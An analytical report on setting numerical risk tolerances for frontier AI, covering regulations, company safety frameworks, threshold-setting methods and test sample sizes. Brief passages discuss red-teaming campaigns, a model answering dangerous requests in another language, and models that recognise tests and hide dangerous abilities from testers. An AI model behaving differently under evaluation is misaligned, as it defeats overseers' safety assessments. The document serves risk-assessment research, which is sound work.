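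Suppose a company sets two risk tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can help a trained biologist and the second if it can help a novice. The company declares the risk acceptable as long as its model stays well below the second tier. These tiers could satisfy the Code's requirement even if the company never stated the likelihood of an attack at either tier.

The Code separately calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. These estimates can be qualitative, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact, or ranges in percentages and euros. Two companies could both write "unlikely" when one means a probability of 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10,000.

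The EU's one advantage over the American states is that a public authority can overrule a company that accepts too much risk. Companies that sign the Code submit their frameworks to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and the Commission can ultimately order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU hasn't published a limit, so companies can't know in advance how much risk the Commission would accept.

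### Voluntary standards

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, describes how organisations can find, measure and manage risks. It does not prescribe risk tolerance, because tolerance depends on the organisation, the use and the law. A hospital and a weapons laboratory could therefore both follow the framework while accepting very different probabilities of disaster. The framework does say that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, and it gives catastrophic risks as one example.

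The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 agreed to define intolerable risk, to publish and explain their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also agreed to take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. But the commitments let companies define a threshold by an estimate of risk, a model's capabilities, its safeguards or how people would use it, and most companies chose capabilities.

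### Words in place of numbers in company policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually specific about severity, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would not be severe by that definition, though it would count as catastrophic under California law. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't specify what probability is low enough.

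Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses language closer to that of risk analysis. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the first critical level for biological and similar weapons if its help to attackers with low or medium resources would lead to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm can be quantified, but the framework sets no numerical limit on it. It requires safeguards that reduce the increased likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level.

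xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 gives the most numbers. It focuses on requests that pose a "non-trivial" risk of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in the company's tests. That limits test results, not annual risk, which also depends on how many such requests users send.

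Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has also relied on periodic reports that directly assess the overall risk from its models. These reports often state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that month, for example, Anthropic judged the risk that the model would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be "very low but not negligible".

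For a harm as bad as an epidemic, one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 1,000,000. A government could accept the second and reject the first, but it can't tell from the words which one the company means.

Companies may also write one policy for regulators and another for themselves. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the legal duty to comply presumably applies to the compliance framework, and a risk limit that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might not be enforceable.

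### The SaferAI assessment

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, supporting each score with quotations and reasons. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which the researchers say a company should express as a probability and a severity. The policies often used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or qualitative.

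SaferAI drew its criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the assessment. The low scores therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what a policy should contain. The study measured companies' written commitments, not their practice, and it predates the revisions companies made in 2026. However, the finding on risk tolerance depends less on the scorers' judgement than the total scores do, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

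The usual argument for capability thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for a binding limit. Suppose competent assessors put the annual risk from one model anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model would pass or fail depending on which assessor the company hired. Assessors would be more likely to agree on whether the model could guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure.

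Stelling and colleagues reply that a company without an explicit tolerance still has an implicit one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts. Outsiders can't easily examine that implicit tolerance. Suppose a company releases a model with an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, and a year later releases another with a risk of 1 in 5,000. It has quadrupled the risk it accepts from a single model, but both releases could fit a policy that requires "acceptable" risk. If the company had published a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have had to hold back the second model or change the limit publicly.

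A tolerance also determines how strong the safeguards must be. If a model without safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards must remove 90% of the risk to meet an annual tolerance of 1 in 1,000, and 99% to meet one of 1 in 10,000. Without a tolerance, a company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to decide whether they are strong enough.

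The defence is right that an unreliable estimate shouldn't trigger penalties automatically, but that doesn't justify keeping the tolerance secret, because a company can choose a tolerance without measuring anything. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, the company doesn't know that the risk is "low" either. It could publish a tolerance, give its estimate as a range and explain why it went ahead. That would let others criticise its reasoning without making one disputed number legally decisive.

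### Amodei's aim of "very small" risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster (Amodei, 2026). He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, and on how societies govern them. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small." He doesn't give a number for "very small", though much can depend on it.

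If the size of the risk depends on people's choices, someone has to decide how small it must be. "Very small" doesn't specify a probability or a time period. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is hard to test without knowing what level of risk he considers safe.

Amodei's essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also quotes Amodei as saying that governments should be able to block training or releases that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, supports that power but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.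 A legal threshold would settle in advance whether a 1% risk was a reason to block a model, though it wouldn't end those disputes.

Lifland also doubts that the United States could make the risk very small by slowing down on its own. He thinks doing so would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require international coordination. He and Amodei may disagree about how fast safety research can reduce the risk, or they may have different levels of risk in mind. If Amodei meant 1% and Lifland meant 1 in 10,000, they could agree about every technical fact and still disagree about how long to wait.

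The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's precautions. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). An outside evaluator could confirm the delay and particular improvements, but could not judge whether the delay was long enough without knowing what level of risk Anthropic was trying to reach.

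### Severity, probability, period and decider

The table lists the severity each text specifies, its nearest equivalent to a maximum probability, the period it covers, and who decides what is acceptable. For company policies, it uses the versions described above.

| Text | Severity | Probability | Period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant effects on health, safety, rights or society | "Acceptable" | None | Developer, subject to the European Commission |
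| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" | None | Developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | "Foreseeable and material" | None | Developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured; otherwise close to California | "Foreseeable and material" | None | Developer, with an outside audit from 2028 |
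| NIST framework | None | None | None | Each organisation |
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" | "Intolerable" | None | Developer, with advice from governments and others |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | None; applies after the harm | One event or any 12 months | Legislature sets the severity; developer chooses the risk |
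| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | "Sufficiently minimize" | None | Company |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale" | "Acceptable" | None | Company |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage | "Non-trivial"; fewer than 1 in 20 restricted test requests answered | None | Company |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic" | "Very low but not negligible", its verdict on one model | None | Company |

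## Ways to choose a number

A legislator who wanted to replace "material" or "acceptable" with a probability would have no agreed way to choose one. Ziosi and colleagues list setting risk criteria among the open problems in managing frontier AI. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators of other technologies have mostly set limits by copying each other, looking at the risks people already take, or comparing costs with benefits. A regulator could also ask the public, or derive a limit from the consequences of a wrong decision. For AI, these methods can give answers that differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

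### Borrowing a limit and adjusting it

The most common method is to copy an existing limit. Koessler and colleagues think this may explain why many regulators use the same limit on individual risk, 1 in 1,000,000 a year. An AI regulator would pick an industry, then adjust that industry's limit for the size of the possible disaster and the share of the total risk it covers.

Suppose the regulator wants to limit the risk of AI-assisted epidemics that kill 200,000 people, and starts from aviation's limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flight. If a crash kills 200 people, the epidemic is 1,000 times as deadly, so the regulator makes the limit 1,000 times as strict. But aviation's limit applies separately to each of perhaps 100 catastrophic failure conditions on each of thousands of aircraft, so the total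 risk it allows is much higher.

| What the regulator takes from aviation | Crashes permitted | Epidemics permitted |
|---|---|---|
| One failure condition on one aircraft | 1 in 114,000 years | 1 in 114 million years |
| All 100 conditions on one aircraft | 1 in 1,140 years | 1 in 1.14 million years |
| All 100 conditions on 10,000 aircraft in constant flight | about 9 a year | 1 in 114 years |

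The strictest row would suit a limit on a single way for a single AI system to fail. A limit on all AI systems together corresponds to the row for the whole fleet, but that row would allow an epidemic that kills 200,000 people about once a century. Adjusting only for the number of deaths is too lenient, because the victims of an epidemic, unlike airline passengers, did not choose to take the risk.

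Maritime regulators also adjusted for benefits. According to Koessler and colleagues, they calculated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. If airlines earned $2 billion for each death, an AI industry with revenue of $200 billion would be allowed 100 expected deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 2,000 annual chance of the epidemic.

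Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth to society. Koessler and colleagues point out that it may leave out benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. It can also overstate benefits. If AI companies doubled their prices without losing customers, a threshold proportional to revenue would allow twice as many deaths for the same benefits.

The main objection to borrowing a threshold from another industry is that its regulators were weighing a different mix of risks and benefits. A borrowed figure is still useful as a default. Campos and colleagues want developers to justify and document any significant departure from other industries' norms, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

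### Inferring a limit from risks people already bear

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring which risks people accept from accident statistics instead of asking them, an approach economists call revealed preference. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 article in *Science*, he assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies through trial and error. He compared activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary risks with similar benefits.

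To apply this to AI, suppose that road accidents kill 1 in 10,000 people a year and that AI is about as beneficial as cars. People who choose to use AI would then accept a 1 in 10,000 annual risk from it. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1 in 10 million for people who have no choice. The conversion is rough, because Starr measured risk per hour of exposure. (His later figures for nuclear power are also uncertain at the lower end. The passage that Khlaaf and West quote gives his design target as 1 in 100 million and also as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which would be 1 in 10 million.)

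*Acceptable Risk* (1981), by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, objects that people may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable. A tenant might live beside a chemical plant because she doesn't know about the danger or can't afford to move. If regulators treated her staying as consent, they would base the standard for new technologies on a past failure to protect her.

Starr's method can go badly wrong when applied to frontier AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Taken literally, Starr's method would imply that society accepts this 5% risk because governments have let companies continue. But many people have never heard of the estimate,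 others don't believe it, and hardly any of them could stop the companies.

Using a chatbot doesn't show that someone accepts the risk either. Someone who asks for a recipe faces the same risk of an AI-assisted epidemic as her neighbour who never uses AI, so she has no reason to consider the epidemic when she decides whether to ask. Starr's assumption of trial and error also fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the limit. Drivers, by contrast, could demand seat belts after seeing the death toll.

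### Asking the public

With surveys and deliberative panels, researchers can ask people what risks they accept instead of inferring it from their behaviour. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. The respondents generally considered current risks too high. This is evidence against Starr's assumption, although members of one civic group may not think like the rest of the country.

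Surveys of the highest risk people would accept from AI are hard to find, and recent surveys are more informative about attitudes. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October, that covered benefits, risks, probabilities and governance and had a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Even a precise measure of how worried people are doesn't determine a limit on risk.

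Asking people how likely they think a disaster is doesn't show how much risk they would accept. A Harvard study adapted a question put to AI researchers in 2023 and compared the answers of 89 people before and after an event on existential risk. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely might accept a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000,000, while someone who thinks it very unlikely might accept 1%.

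To get a threshold, a survey would have to specify the harm, the period, the benefits and what happens if respondents reject the risk. One question might be: "AI could double your income within ten years. In return, what is the highest annual chance you would accept of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people?" People would probably accept more risk if the benefit were a cure for cancer instead.

The answer options a survey offers matter too. The Harvard audience picked from ranges, while the AI researchers could give any number. The audience's median was about ten times the researchers', and the study lists this difference in answer format among the possible reasons, along with a change in the question's wording and the audience having chosen to attend. If the lowest range on a survey of acceptable risk were 0 to 20%, someone who would accept a risk of 1 in 10 would tick the same box as someone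 who would accept 1 in 1,000,000.

Whoever runs the survey must then combine the answers. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 would accept an annual risk of at most 1 in 1,000,000, 30 would accept 1 in 10,000 and 10 would accept 1 in 100. The median is 1 in 1,000,000, but the mean is about 1 in 1,000, because the 10 most permissive people account for nearly all of it. The median is better, since a few extreme answers can't move it much.

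A deliberative panel should handle probabilities this small better than a survey, but deliberation doesn't necessarily produce a number. Raman and colleagues held a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government while writing their recommendations on intolerable AI risks. Partly because of these discussions, they expanded their first draft, which had concentrated on malicious uses of AI, to include harms such as mass discrimination and economic losses. They chose not to recommend specific probabilities. Most participants were specialists, so the discussions can't show what the public would accept.

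The main objection to stated preferences is that people's answers to an unfamiliar question may depend more on its wording than on any settled opinion. A regulator could reduce the problem by giving several versions of the question to different random groups. If the median answer moved from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 when the wording changed, neither figure would be a sound basis for a law.

### Pricing the risk

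Cost-benefit analysis usually starts from the value of a statistical life, the amount that a government will spend to prevent one expected death. The US government generally uses $10 million, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). If AI gave each person benefits worth $1,000 a year, a fatal risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would cancel them, because $10 million divided by 10,000 is $1,000. Benefits of $10,000 a year would justify a risk of up to 1 in 1,000.

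The Stanford economist Charles Jones instead calculates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's American GDP per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even without counting future generations. A regulator would still have to decide what to do about the risk that remains after that spending.

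Multiplying the risk by $10 million also stops working when the risk is large, since few people would accept certain death for $10 million. Faster economic growth would also make people richer in every later year, not just the first. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) builds a model that deals with both problems.

In Jones's model, AI raises growth in consumption from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. In the simplest version, society decides how long to run the AI. Each further year permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a probability δ of killing everyone, a loss valued at six times annual consumption. Running the AI is worthwhile as long as 6δ is less than 10%, so the highest acceptable risk at the start is about 1.7% a year.

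How long society should accept a 1% annual risk of extinction in exchange for 10% annual growth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and write it as γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is greater than 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more, until the risk is no longer worth taking. With γ at 1, society should stop after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much and have run a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

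Jones's fuller version replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk taken when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about AI's benefits.

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

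The cut-offs differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is 2 but not when utility is logarithmic. Suppose being dead has a value of 0 and living at today's American consumption has a value of 6. With logarithmic utility, consuming 55 times as much raises that value to 10, and consuming still more would raise it further. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises it only to 7. Risking 6 to gain 1 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway, which halves the cut-off to 7.1%.

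The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and the cut-off for γ at 2 from 4.9% to 29%. The discount rate, which sets how much less the future counts than the present, can have an even larger effect. When Jones puts much more weight on the future, the cut-off for infinite consumption is about 3% if AI leaves death rates unchanged and 91% if it halves them.

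The 35% figure is the least credible of the cut-offs, because the logarithmic utility behind it also implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones himself finds this unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a different model in which a planner acts for all of humanity. If utility has a ceiling, the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a low risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour if the risk can't fall to zero.

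A single cut-off also hides disagreement between rich and poor. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, someone with average American consumption would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% at the start. The same formula gives 4% for someone who consumes half as much and about 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. Extinction would kill all three, so they can't each have the limit they prefer.

The most important objection is that the model compares AI now with no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better if it lowers the risk. His own assumptions, with γ at 2, suggest that people would lose little by waiting. A regulator who used 4.9% as the limit would approve a 4% gamble today. But if a five-year delay would reduce the risk to below about 3.4%, people would be better off waiting, even with only 2% growth in the meantime.

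Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because if 10% of people died, the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. They would want lower cut-offs than his.

### Working back from the cost of a mistake

A company deciding whether to release a model can make two mistakes. It can release an unsafe model or hold back a safe one. Let L be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a wrong delay, and let p be the probability that the model is unsafe. If we count the cost of a wrong delay as 1, releasing has an expected cost of p × L and delaying has an expected cost of 1 − p. Releasing is no worse than delaying when

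p ≤ 1/(1 + L)

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should release the model only if the chance that it is unsafe is at most 1 in 101, or about 1%. If releasing an unsafe model is 9 times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.01%.

This formula limits the probability the company may assign to a model being unsafe, which is different from the annual probability of a catastrophe. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, which makes its expected damage $10 billion a year. Holding back a safe model for a month costs $100 million, so L is 100. A model that just meets the 1% limit then has an annual catastrophe risk of 1% of 1 in 50, or about 1 in 5,000, assuming safe models cause no catastrophes. A regulator who misread the limit as a 1% annual catastrophe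 risk would allow 50 times as much risk.

The limit also depends on how long the delay would last. If the only alternative to release were a one-year delay, a wrong delay would cost $1.2 billion, L would fall to about 8 and the limit would rise to 11%. The company should therefore compare release with the shortest delay that would produce useful evidence, because comparing it with an unnecessarily long one could justify a hasty release.

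The main objection is that somebody must still choose L, which requires the same judgements about lives and future generations as cost-benefit analysis. There is no agreed figure for how bad human extinction would be. But outsiders can use the formula to infer the judgement a company has already made. A company that releases a model it thinks is 10% likely to be unsafe is acting as if a wrong release were at most nine times as bad as a wrong delay.

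### The results on one scale

Extinction is a convenient case for comparing the methods because limits on individual risk apply to it directly. The table gives the highest annual chance of extinction that each method would allow. Jones's one-time cut-offs are for 10% growth with no change in death rates, and the table spreads them evenly over 20 years. The rows for error costs assume that an unsafe model has a 1 in 50 annual chance of causing extinction.

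| Method | Highest annual chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Revealed preference, for risks that others impose | 1 in 10 million |
| Borrowing, from the British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Error costs, with L at 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Borrowing, from the British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Revealed preference, for risks that people choose | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of a statistical life, with benefits of $1,000 a person | 1 in 10,000 |
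| Error costs, with L at 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Jones's model, γ at 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Jones's model, γ at 2 | 1 in 400 |
| Jones's model, γ close to 1 | 1 in 47 |
| Stated preference | No usable figure for AI |

Much of the spread comes from the benefits each method assumes. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year forever, whereas the British limits come from industries that provide electricity, chemicals and jobs. If AI added only $1,000 a year to each person's income, the case for accepting a 1 in 400 risk would disappear.

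The numbers also have different functions. Jones's cut-off is a break-even point, where the risk cancels the whole benefit of AI. With γ at 2, people facing a 4.9% risk would be no better off than if nobody had built AI, and a risk of about 2.4% would leave them half the gain. The British upper limit works more like a right, which a company may not infringe even if the benefits to others would be large. So a regulator could accept Jones's reasoning and still choose 1 in 10,000, because it wants people to keep most of the benefit or because people never agreed to take the risk.

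An L of 100 is probably much too low for extinction, because that figure came from an example with $500 billion of damage, and the death of everyone would be far worse. The row with L at 10,000 is closer to what the rule would imply, though a critic could defend a much higher ratio.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Whichever number a company chooses, Koessler and colleagues would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company models how an ability could lead to harm, step by step. It then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that number, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

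Suppose the risk threshold is a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, and the company's risk model gives these hypothetical estimates.

| What the model can do | Annual risk without safeguards | Reduction the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Save time for trained virologists | 1 in 50,000 | None |
| Guide a biology graduate through most of the work | 1 in 4,000 | 60% |
| Guide a novice through most of the work | 1 in 500 | 95% |

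The company would set its capability threshold at the level of the biology graduate. If it had chosen a risk threshold of 1 in 1,000, it would need no extra safeguards until the model could guide a novice, and those safeguards would have to remove only half the risk. Campos and colleagues write that fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the level of ability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. They add that developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so in practice a developer often has to limit its model's abilities.

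This arrangement would make the company consider how likely a disaster is. Koessler and colleagues write that companies mostly ask only whether a capability could cause one. That can make a capability threshold too strict, for example when the people who might misuse a model can't get access to it.

However, an error in the risk model would put the capability threshold in the wrong place, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if the capability is very beneficial or if the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. That leaves a large loophole, since a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate. They also suggest a way to narrow it, which is that exceeding the risk threshold could oblige the company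 to notify its regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

Koessler and colleagues also list reasons to make the risk threshold itself stricter or looser. For example, it should be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of accident. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. When they replaced these with one limit for all three, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. If an AI regulator had an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 and wanted separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control, each would have to be about a third of that.

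A shorter period also calls for a stricter limit, because less harm can occur in that time. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months may suit companies' business cycles, but they warn that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A model might contribute to an attack three years after its release, which a limit on first-year harm would not cover.

Greater benefits and more expensive safeguards are reasons for a looser threshold. To account for expense, a regulator could instead use two thresholds, as Britain does, and never accept expense as a reason for exceeding the upper one. Uncertainty calls for a margin of safety. If an estimate might be ten times too low, for instance, a company with a limit of 1 in 10,000 should aim for an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000. Koessler and colleagues would make the margin larger for more serious and less reversible harms, and Raman and colleagues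 also advise erring on the side of safety.

These considerations conflict more than usual for frontier AI, because both its possible benefits and its worst harms may exceed those of any industry regulators have dealt with. Koessler and colleagues think the benefits may make systematic cost-benefit analysis necessary, since there may be no comparable industry. But extinction is irreversible, so before allowing a higher risk because of the benefits, a regulator should check whether a slower or safer route would deliver most of them.

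## Whether compliance can be shown

Once a regulator has chosen a limit, a company has to show that its system stays within it. Stricter limits require more evidence, because rare failures rarely show up in tests. A test of several thousand queries usually can't distinguish a model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries from one that never does.

### The rule of three

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find out what a clean test rules out, we look for the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

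(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A run of 3,000 trials without a failure gives a bound of 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in a million takes about three million trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the 1 in a million bound.

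In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what this means for aircraft software. If a program may fail on only 1 in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time between failures must be about 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help much. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

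They found an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A program that makes one decision a day, but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each decision, would need about 1.3 years of testing. Chatbots partly benefit from this exception, because a company can run many copies at once and send them millions of queries. But someone also has to judge the answers. If an automatic grader missed half the dangerous ones, the company would need twice as many trials.

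### Sample sizes for red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean tests a developer needs before the result is strong evidence of safety. The calculation compares a model whose harm rate is p, which would be too high, with one whose rate is half that, which would be acceptable. Kaur asks for enough tests that a clean result would be 100 times as likely from the acceptable model, an evidence threshold of 0.01:

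[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≤ 0.01

The 0.01 follows from the rule for weighing errors described earlier, if a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong delay and, before testing, the model is as likely to be acceptable as not. The sample sizes also assume that no test produces a harmful answer, that the trials are roughly independent and that the graders keep the same definition of harm throughout.

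| Harm rate per test | Clean tests for a 95% upper bound | Clean tests at Kaur's threshold of 0.01 | Chance that a model with this rate passes 2,100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 915 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9,204 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 92,097 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 921,028 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 9.2 million | 99.8% |

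The last column uses 2,100 tests because the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has that many. A suite of that size provides good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

Kaur's figures are about three times those from the rule of three, mostly because a harm rate of p is hard to distinguish from p/2. If the acceptable model failed a tenth as often instead of half as often, about 51,000 tests would be enough at a harm rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of tests also depends on the starting odds. If the acceptable model failed half as often, an assessor who began by thinking the tested model 90% likely to be unsafe would need about 136,000.

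The assumption that prompts are independent is the most likely to fail. Test designers often write many variations on one prompt, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 10,000 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, they would provide about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts.

### What a clean test leaves out

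A larger test doesn't help if users' requests differ from the test prompts. For example, a model that refuses every dangerous request in English but answers them in Zulu could pass three million English trials. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attacks might look more like the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

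Attackers also adapt, so their success rate isn't a fixed property of the model. Skilled red teams can imitate them, which can be much more efficient than running a long list of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three failed campaigns would then meet the 0.01 threshold. If the team also broke 85% of acceptable models, its failures would be weak evidence of which kind of model it faced. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous ability and could use them to measure how often a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, but that almost none report this rate. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the testers choose each prompt in response to the last answer.

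Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and would hide this from testers. Such a model would pass every trial, so the assessor would have no reason to lower that estimate even after three million clean results.

Finally, trials of one version of a model don't count towards the next. A company that released an important update every month and had to meet a bound of 1 in a million would need three million new trials each month.

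### What statistical certification can certify

*Bounding the Black Box*, a 2026 paper by Natan Levy and Gadi Perl, proposes a way to turn testing into a formal certificate. After a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the operating conditions, the developer runs two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians.

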